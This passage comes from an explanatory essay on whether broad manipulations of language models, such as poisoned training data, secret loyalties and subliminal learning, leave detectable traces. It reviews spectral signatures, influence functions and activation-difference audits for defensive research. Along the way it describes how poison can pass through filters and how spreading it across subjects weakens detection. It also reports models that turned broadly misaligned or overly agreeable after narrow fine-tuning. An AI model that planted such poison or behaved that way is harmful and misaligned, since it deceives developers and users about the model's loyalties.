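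The same referee thought the effect unsurprising, because earlier research had found a single direction that controls whether models refuse harmful requests. On this view, narrow training undoes refusal everywhere. The control experiments count against this explanation, because the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing, and the models that had stopped refusing didn't become broadly malicious. Even if the referee were right, premise 1 would face the same problem, because altering a refusal direction is also a small change with wide effects.

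### Existing switches and arbitrary lists

All these cases use a connection that the model had already learned. Villains in books tend to be bad in many ways, and people who use 19th-century bird names tend to admire the telegraph. A manipulator who wants a combination of behaviors that don't already go together can't rely on such a connection.

Suppose a manipulator wants a model to recommend a particular brand, chosen at random from 16, in each of 10,000 product categories. Knowing the favored brand of pan doesn't help predict the favored brand of kettle. Each choice takes four bits to specify, so the whole list takes 40,000 bits, and no alteration that holds less information could reproduce every possible list. In this sense, premise 1 is true of arbitrary changes, because twice as many categories need twice as much information.

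But 40,000 bits is only 5 kilobytes, half the size of the steering vector for Qwen2.5-32B. This is a theoretical minimum. A real alteration would have to be much larger, because adding the same vector to every text is a poor way to store 10,000 separate choices. Even so, the alteration could grow in proportion to the number of behaviors and still be a tiny part of a 64-gigabyte model.

Changing many behaviors is harder for someone who can only add training data. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, about 520,000 poisoned tokens shifted their largest model's preference between two companies by 11 points. If each of 10,000 unrelated preferences needed that much, the total would be 5.2 billion tokens, a tenth of that model's training data.

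Using an existing switch has a drawback for the manipulator because it also brings every behavior connected to that switch. Someone who wanted GPT-4o only to write insecure code would also have got a model that recommends hitmen. If 20 percent of answers are misaligned, asking 14 questions like the original eight would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. At the 3.4 percent that Drake and Eberstadt measured, it would take 87 questions. A small alteration can still produce conspicuous behavior, so premise 2 can hold where premise 1 fails.

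A secret loyalty falls somewhere between a switch and an arbitrary list of behaviors. It is a single goal, but experiments on malicious personas don't show whether pretrained models already have a direction for it that a little training could strengthen.

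## Whether poisoned examples stand out in the training data

If premise 2 holds for training data, a widely altered dataset should look abnormal to a developer who searches it. A theorem about backdoors in image classifiers supports part of this, but it concerns how far the altered examples are from clean ones, which may have little to do with how much of the model's behavior they change.

### How a few unusual examples change the spread

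Tran and colleagues call the statistical trace they found a spectral signature. It arises because a small, distinctive group affects a dataset's variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose a dataset has 950 clean examples and 50 altered ones, and each example is a single number. The clean numbers average 0, the altered numbers average 12, and each group has a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0.6, so the clean group's average lies 0.6 below it and the altered group's lies 11.4 above. These gaps add 0.95 × 0.6² + 0.05 × 11.4², or 6.84, to the variance. The altered examples therefore move the mean only from 0 to 0.6 but raise the variance from 1 to 7.84.

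Real examples are long lists of numbers, so an investigator uses a covariance matrix, Σ, which gives the variance in every direction. If a fraction ε of the examples are altered, and Δ is the difference between the two groups' means, then

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_altered + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms describe the spread within each group. The third adds variance only along the line between the two means. If that variance is large enough, the direction of greatest variance in the whole dataset points roughly along Δ, and the investigator can calculate that direction without knowing which examples are altered.

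Tran and colleagues proved that this direction separates the groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. "Separates" means that, at some cutoff distance from the overall mean, fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond the cutoff and fewer than a fraction ε of the altered ones lie within it. In the example above, the required gap is about 11σ and the actual gap is 12σ. An investigator who removed everything beyond the cutoff could expect to catch at least 95 percent of the altered examples while losing at most 5 percent of the clean ones.

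The altered examples move the dataset's mean by ε‖Δ‖, so the condition requires a shift of at least √(6ε) × σ. If 5 percent of the data is altered, the lemma guarantees separation once the mean has moved by about 0.55σ. If 0.1 percent is altered, a shift of about 0.08σ is enough, although the altered examples must then lie about 77σ from the clean mean on average. The method may still work for smaller shifts, but the lemma does not guarantee it.

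The threshold rises with the share of altered data, which counts against premise 2. When 20 percent of the data is altered, the mean can shift by almost 1.1σ before separation is guaranteed. Slight changes to many examples can therefore shift the mean further without guaranteed separation than drastic changes to a few.

An investigator with a trustworthy clean dataset can compare the suspect data against it. By Miller's formula, an investigator who also knows which direction to check needs about 2,600 examples from each dataset to detect a shift of 0.08σ, and about 52 to detect one of 0.55σ. Spectral signatures are useful mainly to someone who has no such dataset and must use the clean majority of the suspect data as the reference.

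### The experiment with photographs

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one case, they added images of planes, each marked with a single gray pixel, and labeled them as birds.

The method first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, it records a late layer's outputs for the images with that label and finds the direction in which those outputs vary most. Each image's score is its squared distance from the mean along that direction. The method removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the investigator thinks might be altered, and trains a new network on the rest.

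The altered planes raised the top singular value, a measure of spread in the direction of greatest variance, by 35 percent. Altered cars that the researchers labeled as cats raised it by 85 percent. The second-largest singular value rose by only 8 percent for the planes and 16 percent for the cars, so most of the extra spread lay in one direction, as the formula predicts.

In a larger set of trials, the researchers added 250 altered images to one label. The trigger worked on 74 to nearly 100 percent of test images. A single removal step left 0 to 57 of the altered images. The 57 remained in the trial where the trigger had worked least well, and at most one remained in any trial where it had worked more than 95 percent of the time. After retraining, the networks gave the attacker's label at most 1.5 percentage points more often than networks trained on clean data.

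So the footprint was clearest when the network had learned the trigger best, although the backdoor had almost no effect on ordinary images.

The method failed when applied directly to the pixels. One gray pixel is a tiny change compared with the ordinary differences between photographs, but it predicts the label so reliably that training amplifies it. A developer may therefore have to train on poisoned data before the poison becomes detectable.

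More varied clean data should also make the method less sensitive, because it increases σ. To test this, the researchers merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and added altered cars to it. The cars still stood out, and the removal step caught all of them.

### What counts as abnormal

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recount in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that later attackers who knew about this kind of defense weakened the separation it relies on. They also raise a more basic problem, that a planted pattern can look just like a natural one. When they pasted hats onto training photographs of cats, the network became more likely to label any photograph with a hat as a cat. The training labels were all correct, and cats in hats are merely unusual. Even when nothing has been planted, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on the standard ImageNet collection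 label it "tennis ball".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that an investigator can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern without assuming something about normal data or the attack. They propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data. A pattern's strength is how much one more example of it changes the model's output, an idea related to influence scores. They argue that if this assumption is wrong, some natural pattern would make an even better trigger.

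The covariance argument assumes that the altered examples are a minority and differ from the rest in a shared direction. A broad manipulation may not meet the second condition. Suppose the altered 5 percent consists of ten equal groups, each on a different subject and displaced in its own direction. Each direction then receives only about a tenth of the extra variance. Each group makes up 0.5 percent of the data, so it would have to lie about 35σ from the clean mean to satisfy the lemma's condition, compared with 11σ for a single group of 5 percent. Spreading the same number of altered examples over more subjects can therefore make them harder to detect with this method.

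If every example is altered, ε is 1 and ε(1 − ε) is 0. The extra term disappears because no clean examples remain for the altered ones to differ from, so the change can be detected only by comparison with an outside reference. Every example can be altered when a developer trains one model entirely on another model's output.

### Number lists that carry a preference

In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-authors discovered that a model can acquire another model's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) describes the main experiment. Cloud's team instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on what remained. When asked for its favorite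 animal, the student chose owls much more often than before.

A plausible explanation is that a model uses many of the same weights for every task, so whatever makes the teacher favor owls also slightly changes which numbers it produces. The student starts with the same weights, so the adjustments that help it reproduce those numbers tend to make it more like the teacher in other ways, including its fondness for owls. Cloud and co-authors proved a version of this for models with the same starting weights. Madl (2026) explains in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that a sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output either moves the student toward the teacher or is orthogonal to that direction, moving the student neither closer nor further away.

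A shared base model matters a great deal but may not be strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on number lists and counted how often a student favored the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. This happened in 97 percent of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and in 19 percent when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. In those successful runs, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 points for different ones.

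In subliminal learning, each example carries only a faint signal. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that existing demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. Premise 1 may hold reasonably well here, since changing the model takes a lot of data. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because a large amount of altered data can still look ordinary.

### Traces that a reader can't see

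Cloud and co-authors asked language models to inspect the data, and also gave models many examples in a prompt to see whether they could work out the trait. Neither method identified it, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). But the data must differ from clean data somehow, or the student couldn't learn the trait from it.

In some models, much of the difference is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order but still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in models with 160 million parameters. In models with about a billion parameters, they produced only 5 to 36 percent, so most of the signal there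 must have depended on something else, such as how the numbers followed one another.

A small difference in frequency can't be seen in a single list. Suppose 87 makes up 1 percent of an unbiased model's numbers and 1.2 percent of a biased model's. By Miller's formula, an investigator needs about 43,000 numbers from each model to detect this difference, and 10,000 lists of ten numbers contain more than twice that. Checking a thousand different numbers without adding false alarms would take about three times as much data from each model. A person who read all the lists would still have no reason to connect 87 with owls.

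*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that recovers the trait itself. SALVE searches for the instruction under which the original model would have been most likely to produce the data. In theory, no instruction fits better on average than the one the teacher received. SALVE first puts a block of numbers in place of a written instruction and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the data well. It then asks the model to put the block into words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

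In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting instruction named the teacher's favorite animal. A method in which another language model proposed instructions after seeing examples and scores never named it in 20 runs. When biased lists were mixed with unbiased ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which the data began to change students' preferences. It also recovered the trait from data that hadn't affected the student. The footprint was therefore specific enough to identify the manipulation, given the original model as a reference.

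SALVE was less reliable when the researchers biased the teacher with a steering vector. Also, a single instruction can describe only a dataset's most prominent effects, which is a serious limitation for ordinary training data, where many influences overlap.

Averages give mixed results. Hadley and Gultepe compared a model's mean activations on 512 biased and 512 unbiased number lists and found no sign of the teacher's animal. This suggests that Δ in the covariance argument may contain little useful information even when the data changes behavior. The gradients did reveal the animal when a steering vector had biased the teacher, though less clearly in one of the two models. They did not reveal it when the bias came from an instruction.

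By contrast, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, had some success forecasting biases from average activations. They averaged a model's activations over a dataset, added this average to the model's activations as it answered test questions, and looked for changes in its preferences. Keyword searches and a language-model judge found nothing in the same data.

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
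|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast got the direction right in three of these four cases and was badly wrong about New York. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, but an investigator couldn't tell which result was best without already knowing the answer. They tested only datasets made up entirely of biased examples, so the method might do worse when biased examples are mixed with others.

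Another approach looks for weight changes that are consistent across tasks. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tuned the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, each for a different task, and compared the resulting weight changes. Skills vary from task to task, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way each time. The simplest form of their method divides the average change in each direction by its variance across the datasets. A skill with an average change of 10 and a variance of 25 would score 0.4, while a trait with an average change of only 2 but a variance of 0.1 would score 20.

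This method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying them in advance. It takes the opposite approach to spectral signatures, which look for the direction in which examples differ most. Breadth helps the investigator because a trait that appears in all of a teacher's output is more consistent than one that appears in only some of it. But the investigator needs several datasets from the same teacher, and the method always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait.

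### Poison that survives filtering

The problem extends beyond number lists, which are unusual training data, to ordinary text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that poison made of innocent-looking answers to everyday requests can survive data-level defenses, even when the defender knows how it was made. One of their experiments was the transfer of fondness for the United Kingdom mentioned earlier. The transfer also worked between different model families, so using different base models for the teacher and student is a less reliable safeguard than the number-list experiments suggest.

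Spectral signatures were among the 11 defenses that failed, but this was a hard test for them. Tran and colleagues found the trace in features that a network had learned from the poisoned data, while Draganov and colleagues used features from a separate, general-purpose text model. Their datasets also seem to have consisted entirely of poisoned examples, in which case the covariance term is zero. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how the defense would perform on features from the developer's own model when only a minority of the examples are poisoned.

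The effect depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, whereas for simple triggers it depends on the number of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Even a manipulation that needs a large share of a fine-tuning dataset can therefore pass through filters, so monitoring data alone may miss secret loyalties.

Draganov and colleagues recommend adding audits of the trained model and white-box methods, which examine its internal workings. Their own audits had mixed results. In one, they asked models simple questions, such as what their favorite thing was. A language-model judge flagged something as wrong in 100 percent of evaluations of a model with an untriggered bias toward Reagan, compared with 30 percent for a clean model. An automated tool that held longer conversations barely distinguished the two models.

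Madl's experiments also show why auditing the finished model can help. Madl removed a company's name from the training signal, but the student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level. A search for words that had become unusually likely could detect this. Students also acquired the teacher's tendency to agree with users, at about 63 percent of its strength, and none of Madl's four audits detected it. Excessive agreement is harder to search for than a preference for one name because it can appear in almost any conversation without favoring a particular word.

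## Tracing a behavior back to its training examples

A developer who notices that a model's behavior has changed still has to find out why. OpenAI noticed the goblins in its models' output months before it found their source. If developers could trace a broad effect to the training examples that caused it, they could remove those examples and perhaps learn who planted them.

The direct way to test how a training example affects a behavior is to remove the example, retrain the model and measure the behavior again. Testing each of a million examples this way would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into machine learning.

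### The influence function

The influence of a training example z on a behavior φ is

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The behavior has to be measured as a number, such as the probability of a harmful answer. The behavior gradient, ∇φ, shows how that number would change if each weight rose slightly. The example gradient, ∇ℓ(z), shows the same for the loss on training example z. The minus sign is there because training reduces the loss by moving the weights against the example gradient.

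H is the Hessian, a table showing how sharply the average loss on the training data curves as the weights move. If the other examples strongly constrain a weight, the loss rises steeply on either side of its current value, and one more example can hardly shift it. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this constraint, which Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other examples. Removing one of n examples lowers its coefficient in the average loss by 1/n, so the predicted change in behavior is −I(z)/n.

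Suppose a model predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in kilometers by a single weight, θ. It learned from 100 trips whose squared distances average 25, and training settled on θ = 2. One trip looks suspicious, because it cost $50 for 10 kilometers and the model predicts $20. If the loss is half the squared error, the trip's gradient is −10 × (50 − 20), or −300, and the Hessian is the average squared distance, 25. Let the behavior be the predicted fare for a 20-kilometer trip. That fare is 20θ, so its gradient is 20, and the suspicious trip's influence is

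−20 × (1/25) × (−300) = 240.

Removing the trip should therefore lower the predicted fare by 240/100, or $2.40, from $40 to $37.60. Retraining without it gives θ = 1.875 and a fare of $37.50, so the estimate is ten cents off. If the squared distances had averaged 100 instead of 25, the other trips would have constrained θ more, and the predicted change would have been only 60 cents.

Koh and Liang checked the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They chose an image it misclassified, took the 500 training images with the most influence on that error, and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the error closely matched the actual changes. Influence also differed from resemblance. Some training images of a 7 made the classifier less likely to recognize another 7, because the two images were very different to the classifier.

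For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes approximations that work for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way had 300 million.

### Bad advice with no indispensable example

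In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to look for the cause of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The fine-tuned model then answered 44 general questions ten times each, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values. About 45 percent of the answers scored below 3, which counted as misaligned. Such scores were very rare before fine-tuning.

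To calculate the behavior gradient, the researchers gave better and worse answers to the same question opposite signs, so that the influence scores would reflect misalignment rather than features all the answers shared, such as being in English. They ranked the training examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model. They repeated each experiment with 12 combinations of random starting weights and data order. They also tried using WildGuard, an ordinary classifier of harmful requests and answers, to choose which examples to remove.

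| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Chosen at random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores were clearly informative, since removing the most influential examples and removing the least influential ones gave results almost 15 points apart. But removing the 1,180 most influential examples still left nearly nine tenths of the misalignment.

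This is because the dataset contained far more bad advice than was needed to cause misalignment. Training on a random 5 percent, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the whole set. Some examples had much more effect than others, and the misalignment rate ranged from about 20 to 60 percent depending on which 5 percent the researchers chose. A single pass through 1 percent of the data had little effect, but repeating the most influential 1 percent, about 59 examples, for a training run of normal length recovered most of the misalignment.

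A few dozen examples could therefore be nearly sufficient to cause the behavior, but none was necessary, because hundreds of others could take their place. This makes the behavior hard to trace with an influence function, which estimates what would happen if one example were removed and all the others stayed. If the others are enough to cause the behavior, the correct estimate for each example is close to zero, even though together they caused all of it. In this case, the broad effect could be traced to the dataset but not to a few examples within it.

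The ranking also didn't make clear why some examples were more influential than others. The most influential examples included advice to get a certificate in typewriting to succeed in tech, and to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A suggestion that an engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course was among the least influential. More influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the connection was only moderate. Selecting examples by such qualities changed the model's behavior less than selecting them by influence did.

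### Easy to recognize, hard to rank

WildGuard could detect the bad advice without influence functions. It classified the training examples as unsafe, and when Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, it separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one, so WildGuard would get about one such pair in 5,000 wrong. The influence scores had an AUC of 0.9171, or about one wrong pair in 12.

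Filtering by influence reduced misalignment slightly more than WildGuard did, even though it removed fewer bad examples. The examples it removed had done more to misalign the model.

So premise 2 held for this dataset, because a routine content check before training would have exposed the bad advice, however widely its influence was spread. But tracing would be most valuable for poison that looks innocent, such as the harmless-seeming answers that passed every filter and still transmitted a fondness for the United Kingdom. Success at ranking openly bad advice is weak evidence that influence scores could find that kind of poison.

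### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

The results also depend on how the investigator defines the behavior. A common choice for φ is the model's loss on one answer, which tends to favor training examples that share the answer's wording or subject. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe a model that recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. When they grouped the training examples by theme, ordinary influence functions pointed to legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

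Their alternative measures influence on a trait. They take a direction v among the activations that represents the trait, such as evil, and define the behavior as

φ = v · h,

where h is the model's activations at one layer. The rest of the formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, this version pointed to conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics, each with equal parts good and bad examples. They fine-tuned models on the data, removed the most or least influential examples, retrained, and had a language model score the results for evil. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100. Training on only its most influential examples gave a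 score about ten times as high, because the other examples had been masking most of the effect.

Much faster methods often worked about as well. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian. A method that compares the activations for each training answer with those for the model's own answer took 142 seconds. The simplest method, which only measures how strongly each example activates v, took 57 seconds. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset, where the training examples had little in common with the test questions, but it did best on a real collection of assistant conversations. A model trained on the 5 percent of conversations that this method rated safest had an evil score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for a model trained on the full collection, and followed instructions equally well.

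The two slower methods didn't agree closely about which examples mattered. On three of the four datasets, their scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Two investigators who used different methods on the same model and data could therefore suspect quite different examples.

Concept Influence normally requires the investigator to know which trait to look for. In one small experiment, the researchers avoided this by comparing the internal features of a 33-million-parameter model before and after a backdoor was planted. They then used the newly appeared features to rank the training data, without knowing the trigger or the planted behavior. The ranking scored 0.946 on a measure of precision and recall for which 1 is perfect. But the method relied on having the model from before the manipulation, an excellent reference that few investigators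 would have.

### Poisoned summaries

Influence scores should be more useful when the poisoned examples are a minority and conflict with the clean ones. Thota and Nilizadeh tested this on models that summarize documents in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026). They replaced some training summaries with ones that reversed the document's sentiment, contained toxic language, changed a fact or portrayed a demographic group unfairly. None of the poisoned examples used a trigger.

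The method estimates each training example's influence on about 1,000 clean documents and flags the top 20 percent as suspects. When 10 percent of the data was poisoned, this group contained 71 to 86 percent of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the type of poison, compared with the 20 percent expected from random selection. These figures are averages over several dataset sizes.

Influence alone still left many false alarms. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, the 2,000 suspects would include 710 to 860 poisoned examples and more than 1,100 clean ones. Content checks then removed most of the false alarms. For instance, one check looked for positive summaries of negative documents, and another for facts that the document didn't support. After these checks, 86 to 96 percent of the flagged examples were poisoned.

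Thota and Nilizadeh report that the whole procedure found 84 to 94 percent of the poison. That is more than the first step kept, so the figure must leave out poisoned examples that step had already discarded. If those were counted, the figure would be roughly 60 to 80 percent. This is still a good result, but the researchers designed the content checks for the four kinds of poison they had planted. When they spread the poison evenly across high, medium and low influence, the reported recall fell from 90.4 to 73.8 percent.

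Like spectral signatures, this method depends on a contrast between the poison and a clean majority. In the bad-advice experiment, every example was bad, so a high score could only show that one bad example was stronger than another.

### How far to trust the scores

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate this assumption and that the standard repairs change what the formula estimates. Removing a single example and retraining is also a questionable test, because randomness in retraining can change the result and removing any one member of a group may not reveal the group's effect.

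Influence methods have sometimes performed very poorly on language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The models then complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests, compared with less than 1 percent after training on harmless examples alone, so the 20 harmful examples were clearly responsible. The researchers then used three influence methods to look for the training example that most influenced each harmful answer. For an answer about insider trading, one method picked an example giving tips for recycling paper. Overall, the methods picked a harmful example only 0.1 to 21 percent of the time, while random guessing would have picked one 8 percent of the time.

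A simpler method, which looks for training examples whose internal representations resemble the answer's, was right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of influence functions to errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes to a model's weights, which may not correspond to changes in its behavior.

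DataInf, one of the methods that failed, worked much better for Thota and Nilizadeh on a similar share of poison. Part of the difference may come from the task, since finding most of the poison in the top fifth of a ranking is easier than ranking a harmful example first. Thota and Nilizadeh also averaged over about 1,000 documents, while Li and colleagues traced one answer at a time. If averaging helped, a broad effect would be easier to trace than a narrow one, because it gives the investigator more affected answers to average. But the evidence for this is mixed, as Kowal and colleagues found little difference between using one answer and using five.

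*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether influence scores predict the effects of real changes to the data. The researchers studied how often four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions, and used the scores to select the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples that seemed to encourage this most and the 2.5 percent that seemed to discourage it most. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the behavior in the wrong direction. But keeping the questions and rewriting the answers changed the behavior much more than doing the same to random examples. The scores had identified examples relevant to the behavior, but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them.

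Researchers have tried using influence functions for data poisoning too, but Luo and colleagues note that the effects were reliable only in vision models.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more direct test of tracing. They trained two models on the same data, except that they removed every sentence containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact from the second model's data. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were probably the source, and influence functions should identify them. On average, the sentences the functions picked out were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself. An investigator who relies on the scores may therefore find related sentences but miss the ones that caused the behavior.

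The scores also don't transfer well between models. When Paulo and colleagues ranked the same bad advice with different models, the rankings for automotive advice mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and some correlations for career and educational advice were negative. Rankings from repeated training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Removing examples according to another model's scores usually changed misalignment less than using the model's own. An investigator therefore needs the affected model as well as its training data. Someone who has downloaded a finished model without the data can't calculate these scores and has to look for traces in the model itself.

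## Traces left in a model's activations

Anyone with a finished model can run it on ordinary text and record its activations. If they can compare these with activations from a clean version of the same model, a change that acts on every input is among the easiest to find, even if it is too slight to notice in any single answer.

### Why averaging works

Take one activation whose value varies from text to text with a standard deviation of σ, and a manipulation that adds 0.1σ to it on every text. A single text tells an investigator almost nothing, because the clean model exceeds its own average by that much on about 46 percent of texts. But random variation partly cancels in an average, while the offset doesn't. The average over n texts has a typical random error, or standard error, of σ/√n. An offset of d standard deviations therefore lies

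d × √n

standard errors from the clean average. With d = 0.1 and n = 900, this is 0.1 × 30, or three standard errors. A clean model would stray that far in either direction only about 0.3 percent of the time.

An investigator who doesn't know which activation to check needs a stricter threshold. In a layer with 5,120 activations, about 14 would cross three standard errors by chance. A threshold of five standard errors would prevent nearly all such false alarms, and the offset would reach it after 2,500 texts.

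These figures assume that the investigator knows the clean average precisely. Running both models on the same texts can require far fewer texts, because a text that raises an activation in one model usually raises it in the other. If the difference between the models varies only a fifth as much as the activation itself, 36 texts are enough to place the offset three standard errors from zero. If a constant offset of this size caused a slight political slant in every answer, comparing activations could reveal the manipulation with much less work than ordinary testing, which needs 39,000 answers per model.

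Broad manipulations are much easier to detect this way than narrow ones. If the manipulation acts on only a share p of texts, the average offset shrinks to pd, and reaching three standard errors takes (3/(pd))² texts. When p is 1 percent, the investigator needs nine million texts instead of 900.

This is the best support for premise 2 so far, but it applies only if the manipulation pushes activations in the same direction each time. A manipulation that promotes a different brand for every kind of product might push them in many directions, and the pushes could largely cancel out. Harmless updates leave offsets too, so an investigator who finds one still has to determine whether it came from a manipulation.

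### Putting the difference into words

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed the Activation Difference Lens to find traces of fine-tuning in a model's activations. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, it subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions.

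The researchers translate an average difference into words using a prompt that repeats arbitrary words in pairs and ends with a question mark. They replace the model's activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference, and the model then tends to predict words related to what the difference represents. For a model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes, the predicted words included "culinary" and "masterful". Between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the kind of training.

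The researchers also use the difference as a steering vector, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. One model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had each learned one of five false facts from synthetic documents. Six had become emergently misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Another six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and the last was the cat-preference model.

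Minder and colleagues tested whether the traces would help an investigator by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asking it what each model had been fine-tuned for. Other agents could only talk to the models. All the agents could compare the models' answers from before and after fine-tuning. A separate model graded their conclusions from 1 to 5, and a grade of at least 2 meant the agent had identified the broad aim.

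| What the agent had | Questions it could ask | Models whose broad aim it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% |

A grade of 2 is a fairly low standard. For a false-fact model, the agent only had to name the general topic, such as cake baking. For a misaligned model, it had to identify the subject of the training data or recognize that the advice was bad. The agent with activation differences and five questions reached a grade of 4 on 30 percent of the models, while the agents limited to conversation almost never did.

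### Narrow training leaves the clearer trace

Minder and colleagues found little when they applied the same method to ordinary chat training. They compared three pretrained models with the chat versions their developers made from them. The activation differences were generally no more informative than a single model's average activations. For one model, seven Chinese phrases at one position, such as "on this basis", might have been relevant.

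Chat training affects nearly every conversation with a model, whereas false facts about cake matter to few users. If broader changes always left clearer traces, chat training should have been easier to identify than the false facts.

The narrow training was easier to read, but not because chat training changed the activations less. In another experiment, the researchers compared models that had learned false facts with the pretrained models from before chat training, so the difference in activations included the effects of both kinds of training. This made the difference substantially larger, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

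"Little trace" here means that the method revealed no describable theme in the difference. Other tests could easily show that the model had changed. The researchers lacked the real chat-training data, so they judged relevance using a substitute dataset and a generic description of chat training, which may have made the test less sensitive. But three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret medical, food or satellite images fell in between, with weak traces that sometimes let the agent identify the training. Their datasets were more varied than those used for the 33 test models.

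The emergently misaligned models were trained on data about a single subject, but their behavior changed on many subjects. For three of the six models, the agent recognized bad training data or abnormal behavior from the activation differences alone. So the clarity of the trace seems to depend on how uniform the training data is, not on how few behaviors change.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by always favoring cake-related text, since the training set has no documents on other subjects where this would raise the loss. The theme then appears in the model's activations even when it reads the start of an unrelated web page.

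To test this, they removed the trace while the fine-tuned model was running. If δ is the average difference and P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along δ, the replacement activation is

h̃ = P h_before + (I − P) h_after.

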